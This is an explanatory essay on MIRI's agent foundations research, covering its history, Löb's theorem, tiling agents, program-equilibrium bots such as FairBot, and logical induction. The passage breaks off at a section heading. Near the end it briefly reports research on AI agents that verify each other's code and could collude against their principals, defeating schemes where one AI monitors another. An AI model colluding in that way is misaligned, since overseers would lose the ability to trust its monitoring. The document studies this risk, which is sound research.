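# How mathematical opacity shaped the uptake and critique of agent foundations research

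## MIRI, agent foundations and what makes research hard to judge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk that AI systems smarter than people could cause a catastrophe. From 2013 it pursued *agent foundations*, research on the basic theory of idealised agents, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Its researchers largely used mathematical logic to study how such an agent should reason and decide, and when it should trust itself or a successor that it builds. Funders and outside researchers found the results hard to assess. It is unclear whether this was because few of them could read the mathematics, though that is the obvious explanation.

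MIRI has since changed course. MIRI (2025) said it had two teams, one for communications and one for governance. The newsletter *Announcing* (2026) describes MIRI's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about frontier AI and the need for a global halt.

### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, recalled that until 2004 the institute was just Eliezer Yudkowsky, doing early theory. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, including the annual Singularity Summit conference and a long series of essays called the Sequences. In early 2013 the institute announced its present name. It had handed the conference to Singularity University and its rationality training to a separate organisation, and it now gave priority to what it called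 "Friendly AI math research". Friendly AI was its term for a self-improving AI with stable, humane values.

At the end of 2013, the new research institute had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Much of the year's theory came from five workshops attended by 35 researchers. Muehlhauser still thought the year had produced about as much public research as all the earlier years combined.

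MIRI chose mathematics partly because it expected more outsiders to engage. MIRI (2013) divided the open questions about Friendly AI into philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state crisply, and mathematics problems, which a newcomer could pick up. Research on AI strategy got little academic attention because it rested on assumptions that other scholars did not share, whereas a mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a well-stated problem and enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk. MIRI had some evidence for this, since the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

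There were other motives. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a participant from MIRI gave two: nobody else was going to make the technical progress, and some insights about strategy would come only from doing the technical work. (Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving.)

The main dates in the story are these:

- **2000:** The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opens.
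- **Early 2013:** The institute, now called MIRI, turns to technical research.
- **2014:** MIRI publishes its agent foundations agenda.
- **2016:** MIRI adds a machine-learning agenda; Open Philanthropy reviews the agent foundations work and grants MIRI $500,000.
- **November 2018:** MIRI announces that it will keep most new results private.
- **June 2024:** The agent foundations team leaves MIRI.

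### The problems, and why MIRI thought they mattered

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system much more capable than its makers would by default have reasons to take resources from people and to resist correction. Starting from this worry, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that testing alone could never justify trust in such a system. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm, set to produce an oscillating circuit, arrived at a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have found that design.

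They also wanted a formal understanding of what problem the system should solve and why this particular system solves it. The second question had to wait until such systems existed, but they thought work on the first could start at once. They compared the situation to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that traces every line of play through a branching tree of moves. Searching the whole tree is infeasible, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut deserves confidence.

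MIRI used the name *highly reliable agent design* (HRAD) for the search for a complete, principled account of this kind, covering reasoning and decision-making in general. HRAD, with four topics, took up the most space in the agenda, which also had parts on agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and on how an agent could learn what to value.

*World models that include the agent.* In Ray Solomonoff's standard idealised theory of learning, a predictor receives data bit by bit from an unknown computable environment and gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about it. The predictor stands outside that environment, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to understand. Nobody had a formal account of which hypotheses describe worlds that contain the reasoner, or how to weigh them. It is also difficult to specify a goal when the system's model of the world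 may change. If someone defines "diamond" as an arrangement of atoms and the system then adopts a quantum model of physics, it needs some way to identify diamonds in the new model.

One problem in decision theory is that a deterministic program will take only one action, but to choose well it must evaluate what would happen if it took each of the others. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The copy will make the same move as the program. Standard causal reasoning nevertheless treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither player can physically affect the other, and so recommends betrayal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a rule that accounts for the logical connection between the two moves, but they could not say exactly what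 that connection was. For example, it was unclear whether it holds if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if the opponent's move matches only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Suppose a ball enters a box through its only opening, passes through a complicated mechanism, and leaves by one of two exits. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about which mechanism is in the box. It cannot represent the uncertainty of a person who knows exactly how the mechanism is built but cannot work out where the ball will come out, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Nearly all practical reasoning is done by people and machines in that person's position.

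An AI system might improve its own code or build a better system. It cannot approve the successor by predicting everything it would do, since if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. MIRI called this kind of reasoning about a more capable successor *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict an agent smarter than oneself.

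Soares and Fallenstein picked these topics partly because they were "uncrowded". They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community already worked on it. This policy makes sense for someone trying to add to what others do, but when hardly anyone else studies a problem, few people are ready to referee work on it. MIRI would probably have had trouble finding people to judge its work on such topics whatever notation it used.

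Explaining how a solution would make AI safer was harder. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that progress on these topics might help people build intelligent systems in general, and that some readers saw decision theory and logical uncertainty as generic AI theory. They answered that the theory was necessary for building a trustworthy system but not a dangerous one. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), by then MIRI's executive director, described a more modest aim. He wrote that the solutions were always meant to provide "deconfusion", which is getting to the point where people can think about a subject such as optimisation without talking nonsense, rather than to show anyone directly how to build a safe system.

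### Formal systems, proof and self-reference

MIRI's interest in logic came mostly from the problem of successors. People sometimes use formal proof when they need very high confidence in software, such as an autopilot, so Soares and Fallenstein started with agents that rely on proof.

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of starting assumptions called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For instance, one rule lets us derive "the lamp is lit" from "if the switch is on, the lamp is lit" and "the switch is on". A proof can be very hard to find, but once it is written out in full, a patient person or a computer can check it.

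The system that matters most here is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about the whole numbers. Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so "there is a proof of this sentence" becomes a statement about numbers. The same coding works for computer programs and for machines like the one in the box. For that machine, some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when the ball drops through the first exit. Sentences of arithmetic can therefore be about what arithmetic can prove, and this self-reference recurs in MIRI's papers. Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to the subject accompanied MIRI's *New report* (2015), wrote that the same kind of self-reference arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

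A system that can refer to itself is limited in what it can prove about itself. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its opposite. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "this action is safe", so its proofs can't guide action. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as "no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency" (an inconsistent theory can, but only because it proves everything).

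An agent that acts only when it has proved the action safe faces a problem when it considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule in the same formal system. To approve the successor without checking each of its future actions, the agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's conclusions are sound too. That argument requires the agent to prove that its own system is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. MIRI called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*, after Löb's theorem, a related result from 1955.

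Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that real AI systems weigh probabilities rather than wait for proofs. They replied that many of the same obstacles had already appeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

### Four obstacles to judging a result

A patient reader without training in logic can follow all of this and still not be able to tell whether MIRI's research was any good. At least four things can make the research hard to judge. One is *mathematical opacity*, the difficulty of judging research because of the mathematics it is written in.

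Sometimes the research is hard to judge because the proofs are hard. For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy sought outside academics to assess four of MIRI's papers. It found two reviewers for each of three papers but only one for the fourth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on self-reference in a formal system that proof-checking software uses. People with the right background for that paper were particularly scarce. The solution to this kind of problem is a better-matched specialist or more time.

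A specialist may also confirm every line of a proof without knowing whether the theorem makes AI any safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, observed that how HRAD was supposed to help "has been vague". They found four different arguments, ranging from the weak claim that the research helps clarify some topics in AI safety to the strong claim that it would yield a theory precise enough to predict the behaviour of any agent. Some critics attacked the strongest version, although no MIRI researcher seemed to have put it forward. Skill in logic hardly helps to settle such a dispute, because the two sides are not arguing about the theorems.

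Researchers also sometimes have reasons for their work that they never write down. Soares admitted that the papers he wrote for academic publication "do a pretty bad job of saying what I was previously confused about". He valued a result for the confusion it removed, and a reader who cannot see that confusion may well find the result trivial. This problem is easy to mistake for a vague link to AI risk, but the remedy is different. Somebody at MIRI could in principle have written the missing explanation, whereas a vague link may stay vague even after everyone has written down all they think.

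Finally, reviewers may not have access to the result. The 2016 review was also meant to cover logical induction, MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Open Philanthropy staff member Daniel Dewey and technical adviser Paul Christiano heard a presentation and based their reviews on that.

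These obstacles can feel alike to an outsider. Someone who gives up on the third page of a paper full of symbols will probably blame the symbols, and will never learn whether the remaining pages explained why the problem mattered. But at least some early readers wanted more mathematics. Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that perhaps the most common complaint he heard from top researchers was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to understand without more effort than they wanted to spend.

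### The claims at issue

The idea that mathematics shaped MIRI's fortunes combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- **The mathematics limited who could evaluate the work.** Open Philanthropy did report a shortage of qualified judges. It put the shortage down to MIRI's unusual priorities and to work that did not always fall within any academic subfield, which is a different complaint from hard proofs.
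- **It limited who joined.** Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". He also said that it had required a very close fit in "research taste", and plenty of able logicians would fail that test.
- **It reduced how much money MIRI received.** A funder may hold back because it cannot judge the research, or because it has judged the research and thinks little of it. Only a funder of the former sort supports the claim.
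- **It brought about MIRI's changes of strategy.** This can apply only to the changes after 2013, since the change of that year was the turn towards mathematics. When the agent foundations team left in 2024, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. That would have been a reason to stop even if every outsider had been able to follow the proofs.

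## The mathematics a reader had to follow

Many of MIRI's early papers rest on a theorem whose proof takes twelve lines. A student partway through a first course in mathematical logic can check the proof in an evening, but may well still have no idea why anyone would want the theorem for AI. By contrast, the purpose of logical induction is fairly easy to explain, but the paper runs to about 130 pages.

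### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer a question from another logician, Leon Henkin. Henkin had asked whether the system proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. The answer is not obvious, but Löb showed that the system always proves such a sentence.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to take up the subject, distinguishes two notations that look alike, "S ⊢ P" and "□P", where S is a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. "S ⊢ P" is a statement, made from outside the system, that S has a proof of P. "□P" is a sentence in the language of S, a long statement about whole numbers that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of P. So only □P can appear inside a proof in S.

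The proof relies on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- *Necessitation:* if S ⊢ A, then S ⊢ □A. Given an actual proof, S can confirm that it is one.
- *Distribution:* S ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B, and S proves that they do.
- *Internal necessitation:* S ⊢ □A → □□A. S proves that whenever A has a proof, "A has a proof" has one too.

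Löb's theorem is that if S ⊢ □P → P, then S ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem implies that the formal system S proves □P → P only for sentences P that S can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P means only that if there is a proof of P in S, then P is true, and one would expect a sensible system to prove that about every sentence, including those it cannot settle.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence. For any P, a standard result called the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ such that S ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). Loosely, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then P". An old paradox in English has the same form: "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it says holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.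 Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because the argument then needs the extra premise □P → P.

Each line below is a theorem of S.

1. ψ → (□ψ → P). This is one half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)). Necessitation, from line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P). Distribution, from line 2.
4. □(□ψ → P) → (□□ψ → □P). Distribution again.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P). From lines 3 and 4.
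6. □ψ → □□ψ. Internal necessitation.
7. □ψ → □P. From lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P. The premise of the theorem.
9. □ψ → P. From lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ. Line 9 is the other half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
11. □ψ. Necessitation, from line 10.
12. P. From lines 9 and 11.

Everything down to line 7 holds for any P at all. The premise does its work in line 8.

If P is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P means "0 = 1 has no proof", which says that S is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that if S proves its own consistency, S proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also applies to true sentences. For example, a strengthened finite version of Ramsey's theorem in combinatorics is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot even prove that if it proves this theorem, the theorem is true.

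To check the twelve lines, a reader needs the logic of "if" and "and" and has to keep track of the boxes. The harder work is proving the diagonal lemma and internal necessitation, which requires coding sentences and proofs as numbers in detail. Other writers usually cite textbooks for those proofs. None of this mathematics is about agents or AI. LaVictoire wrote the introduction that MIRI published in 2015 to explain why so many of its papers cited Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955.

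### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Return to the agent that acts only on proofs of safety, and let both it and its successor use S. The agent knows that for any action b the successor takes, S will have a proof that b is safe. To conclude that the successor is safe, the agent needs S to prove

□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

for every action b. This has exactly the form of the premise in Löb's theorem. So if S proves it for some b, then S proves outright that b is safe. An agent that could justify its trust this way could also prove, knowing nothing about reactors, that draining a reactor's coolant is safe.

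If the agent accepts "whatever my successor proves is true" for every sentence, and not just for sentences about safety, then S is inconsistent. The agent then accepts that if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. So by Löb's theorem S proves 0 = 1, and every sentence follows from that contradiction.

Engineers could try to add the trust as an assumption by extending S to a new system S\* with the axiom □P → P for every P. If □ means provability in S\* itself (the diagonal lemma makes such circular axioms possible), then S\* satisfies the derivability conditions, Löb's theorem applies, and S\* proves everything. If □ means provability in the old system S, this problem does not arise, but S\* is then stronger than the system whose theorems it endorses. The agent has therefore justified trust only in a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. A system is sound if it proves only true sentences.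 Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which gives the proof in drawings, states that "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent".

The twelve lines contain all the mathematics of the Löbian obstacle. To see why the obstacle might matter for AI, a reader also needs a reason to think that a self-improving system would rely on something like proof.

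Yudkowsky gave a reason for focusing on proofs in the 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a 20,000-word draft paper on work with Marcello Herreshoff. "Tiling" agents approve successors much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats. If each rewrite of an AI's code carried an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a system that rewrote itself a thousand times would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Tests on sample problems leave some such risk at every step, but a chain of proofs does not accumulate risk in this way, because if the axioms are true then every theorem is true, however many there are. Yudkowsky added that early self-modification would take place inside a computer chip, an environment predictable enough for proofs to apply.

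He also wrote that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The draft gave technical ways round the obstacle for agents that reason by logic, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Stuart Armstrong had noted in the same year that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports, but he did not show that such reasoners would approve successors like themselves. Twelve years later, *Understanding Trust* sketched some basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. Critics went on to dispute, among other things, how much the logical version matters if real systems are probabilistic.

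### A tower of weaker and weaker systems

A system can safely include axioms stating that a weaker system is reliable, so a finite chain of trust is easy to build. The first system, T₀, is Peano arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ is T₁ plus the corresponding axioms about T₁, and T₃ is T₂ plus the corresponding axioms about T₂. None of these systems has an axiom about its own reliability, so Löb's theorem does not make any of them inconsistent.

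Now take an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace its own code. Call a version safe if neither it nor anything it installs, directly or through later versions, ever overwrites the file. With n = 3, the versions A, B, C and D look like this:

| Version | What it requires before installing a replacement | System used to prove this version safe |
|---|---|---|
| A | a proof in T₂ that the replacement is safe | T₃ |
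| B | a proof in T₁ that the replacement is safe | T₂ |
| C | a proof in T₀ that the replacement is safe | T₁ |
| D | it never installs one | T₀ |

The programmers check version A by reasoning in T₃. Suppose A installs a replacement. Then T₂ proves that the replacement is safe. T₃ has the axiom that whatever T₂ proves is true, so the replacement is safe. As long as A's own code leaves the file alone, A is safe too. The programmers can conclude this without knowing what the replacement will be.

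A can approve version B by the same argument one level down. Anything B installs has been proved safe in T₁, and T₂ has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. B can approve C in the same way, using T₁ and T₀. C has only T₀ when it examines D. T₀ has no axiom endorsing any system, so C cannot use it to approve a program that keeps installing whatever is proved safe. D has to be a program that plain arithmetic can verify directly, and the simplest such program keeps its existing code.

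The chain therefore stops after three rewrites. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand, but each version would still have to reason in a weaker theory than the one before, which is a problem for a machine that is supposed to improve itself.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a tower of this sort in HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which is stronger than Peano arithmetic. They worked with two copies of this logic. Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4 runs, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic as mathematical objects inside outer HOL, so that outer HOL can prove things about what inner HOL proves. They wanted to be able to infer φ in outer HOL once outer HOL had proved that inner HOL proves the copy of φ.

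Because of Gödel's theorem, this step needs an extra assumption, and they used one from set theory, that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an infinite size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The sets below that size form a self-contained universe in which the usual axioms about sets hold, and the sentences of inner HOL can be interpreted as statements about that universe.

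The argument then uses an earlier proof by Kumar and others that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every such universe. The new work was to build a particular universe in which the copy of a sentence is true only if the original is true outside. Every object in outer HOL that the sentence involves therefore needs a faithful counterpart inside. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that produces a theorem about each piece of a formula. For the expression "the number after x", for example, it proves that the inner copy of the expression denotes the counterpart of that number. The software also has to replay inside the universe every definition that the formula depends on.

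A universe cannot contain a copy of itself, so the assumption that justifies the step outside is not available again inside. This is why a tower of cardinals is needed. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) described the result as showing that if n inaccessible cardinals are enough to prove a formula inside, the formula is true outside as long as n + 1 of them exist. The number of cardinals serves the same purpose as the subscript on T. A system that assumes three can endorse one that assumes two, which can endorse one that assumes one. The paper then assumes an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals and implements *model polymorphism*, Fallenstein's technique for using such reasoning repeatedly in a system that replaces itself.

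The idea of a tower fits on half a page, but according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein did this work because he thought that people who studied only the theory might misjudge where the engineering would be hard. The work did reveal difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from a feature of HOL that lets one symbol apply to many types of object, as "list of" applies to numbers and also to other lists. There are infinitely many such uses, so the software handles only the finitely many that occur in the formula it is given.

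Checking this HOL4 work requires some set theory, some model theory (the study of what formal sentences are true of), and knowledge of how proof assistants handle types. Few people know all of that. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. But HOL4 checks every theorem the software produces, so the reader mainly has to check that the definitions mean what they should. The argument that this work matters to AI is the same as for the Löbian obstacle, with the added premise that future systems will have parts precise enough to prove theorems about.

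### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent considering a copy of itself as a successor, but it is useful when the copy is an opponent. In one example, two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each reads the other's source code before it moves. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

Game theorists had long known of a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and no opponent can take advantage of it, but a single extra space in one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Assuming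 that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

What FairBot does against another FairBot is not obvious. Each is waiting for a proof about the other, who is waiting in turn. Both cooperating would be consistent with the rules, and so would both defecting. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". Peano arithmetic proves each of the following:

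1. □B → A and □A → B. These come from reading the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). From line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of both sentences contains a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). From lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. Löb's theorem.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. When they are exact copies, the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to its own provability, so the game is an instance of Henkin's question from the 1950s about whether such sentences are provable. Barasz and colleagues credit the cooperation result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft. It also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages and for some pairs that use different formal systems. Levine, a working mathematician, called the theorem "deeply surprising to me".

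The proof also explains why two FairBots don't both defect. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so the self-fulfilling outcome is cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reverses this rule in a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. By the same argument, there is a proof that each copy defects, and each defects because it finds that proof.

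FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely defect and take the 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this weakness. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The stronger system is needed for the same reason as the tower. FairBot defects against a program that always defects only if it finds no proof that the program cooperates. Such a proof would contradict a fact that Peano arithmetic can establish, so ruling it out requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

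All of this is easy to check. The five lines need only Löb's theorem and elementary logic, and a mechanical procedure determines what happens when any two programs of this family meet. Two of the paper's authors confirmed the results with a computer program that applied this procedure.

#### Programs with a limited budget

FairBot as described would not work as a program, because if no proof exists it searches forever and never defects. Barasz and colleagues instead treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic. They called this a "bait-and-switch" and said that versions with bounded proof length would justify it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) supplied the bounded version.

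The notation □ₖP means "P has a proof of at most k characters", and FairBotₖ searches only proofs up to that length, so its search always ends. Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate once k is large enough. This is surprising because each copy must find a proof of at most k characters about what the other finds when it searches all proofs of at most k characters, and any such proof would seem to have to be longer than k. The result follows from Critch's theorem, which in the case that matters here concerns a family of sentences p[k], one for each k. If the system proves for every k that □ₖp[k] → p[k], then p[k] is true for every k above some threshold. When p[k] is "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy", the premise holds by inspection of the program.

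Roughly, it works because a proof can refer to a search without carrying it out. The proof has to include the budget, k, but a budget of a million characters takes only seven digits to write. As k grows, it soon exceeds the length of the proof.

The theorem does not give the threshold. Levine lists finding it as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak system and two explicit programs, then tabulating the smallest k at which cooperation appears. Until someone finds usable numbers, nobody can tell whether the result describes programs that could exist or only programs with absurdly large budgets.

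The bounded results also require more care than the five-line proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell listed conditions that a formal system should meet, such as that the time to expand and check a proof is proportional to its length, but did not fix a particular system. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified one in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and proved the results in Lean, another proof assistant. The work took about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents over about two months. It confirms that the bounded FairBot (which they call DupocBot) cooperates with itself for large k, and shows that one of the examples in the 2022 paper was wrong.

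Yet one of the new results has a proof that is easy to follow. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when the bounded FairBot meets CUPOD, and the problem stood for four years. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code turns it into the other. The formal system treats the two words symmetrically, so the exchange also turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Applying the exchange to the match swaps the players and flips every action, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the budget.

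Some matches between programs remain unsettled because they depend on the open question of whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of n symbols ends in a contradiction. This affects any program whose decision depends on proving that another program's search has failed, since such a proof may take more work than the search did.

Levine thinks the FairBot theorem bears on AI because AI agents are starting to deal with one another, and programs can be transparent to each other in a way that people cannot. He also warns that agents that can verify each other's intentions could collude against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues start from that risk. Several safety schemes use one AI system to criticise or monitor another, and they fail if the two cooperate. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs with more information about their opponents generally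 cooperated more, and the researchers suggest that designers should control how much AI agents can learn about each other. Some readers can therefore take the theorem as a hopeful sign about cooperation between machines, and others as a warning.

Both readings require AI systems to know reliably how other systems will act. Duclaux and colleagues accept that full access to an opponent's code is a strong assumption. In practice, one system may only be able to query another, or may know little more about it than which company made it. The five-line proof does not show how much of the result still holds under these limits.

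### Probabilities for mathematical facts

FairBot either has a proof or does not. Someone who is logically uncertain, like the person who knows how the box works but not where the ball will come out, needs degrees of belief in between. One example is the sentence φ, "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7". No computer can come close to calculating that digit, and with ten possible digits and no reason to favour one, a sensible person would give φ a probability of about 10%.

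Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a statement φ that the axioms of arithmetic can prove or disprove. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, φ must too. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and φ probability 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument about the 87,653rd digit of π and traces recognition of the problem back at least to 1950. A natural repair is to apply the law only after somebody has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine what probability to use before then.

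"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. For every sentence φ in a formal language, a share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a reasoner publishes a price for every share, and the price of the share in φ is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves new theorems, and these gradually settle which shares pay out.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at the published prices. It must be efficient, meaning that the time needed to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without this limit, a trader could compute the digits of π for itself and beat any market. Each day, the trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each outcome that the theorems so far still allow. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor while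 the highest of them grow without limit, so that it risks a limited amount for an unlimited possible gain. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose, for example, that the market priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every n. A trader could sell one share at a time, waiting for deduction to reveal each digit before selling the next share. After a thousand sales it would have taken in $500 and paid out about $100, and it could continue forever. A market with these prices therefore fails the criterion. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the prices have to settle at about 10 cents.

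A similar argument applies to sentences that exclude each other. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1 for each input but takes a very long time to run. If the market priced "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at $1 each, a trader could sell both for $2 and never owe more than $1. By repeating this on more and more inputs, the trader could profit without limit. The prices must therefore come to reflect that the two outputs exclude each other, often long before anyone could run the program.

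The criterion is weaker than these examples suggest. It does not require a price of 10 cents for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit on any given day, because it rules out only unlimited profits and a single mispriced share offers a finite one. A market can be badly wrong about any finite number of sentences for any finite time and still satisfy the criterion. All the guarantees concern the long run, and "Logical Induction" acknowledges that its bounds on how long convergence takes are poor.

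Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces a market no efficient trader can exploit. Each trader's trades vary continuously with the prices, so a fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees that there are prices at which that trader gains almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. The algorithm runs through a list of all efficient traders, caps the losses of each, and merges them into one large trader. Every day it sets prices at which the merged trader gains almost nothing. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, and the prices rule that out.

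"Logical Induction" derives a long list of properties from this one criterion, some of which concern self-reference. A logical inductor (any system of prices that meets the criterion) comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and it gives its future beliefs more weight than its present ones. Löb's theorem shows that a reasoner that works by proof cannot have this sort of confidence in itself without being able to prove every statement. A logical inductor can have it because it never has to accept a general principle that whatever it comes to believe is true.

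Checking the paper takes some theoretical computer science and enough topology to follow the fixed-point theorem, but the difficulty is mostly its length. The construction of the algorithm takes up about nine pages, and proofs of the various properties fill around fifty more at the end. A reader who wanted only to confirm that a logical inductor exists could skip much of this. There are shorter versions, including *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), but someone who reads only a summary has to take the longer proofs on trust. More time would overcome these difficulties, but it would not help much in judging the importance of the Löbian obstacle, which has a one-page proof but matters only to the extent that future AI systems turn out to be of the relevant kind.

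The purpose of logical induction is easier to grasp. Levine gives the example of an agent that must judge how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before any proof is available. But Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses computing resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its relevance to AI therefore depends on whether an ideal standard for such judgments would help people understand or build systems that make them quickly, which the 130 pages of proofs do not address.

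## Why MIRI worked in logic and who took the work up

MIRI used logic for years without expecting anyone to build an advanced AI system out of it. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, wrote that such systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based" and need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. His reasons for using logic anyway were mostly practical, and they also affected who could join the work and who would want to.

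### What logic offered

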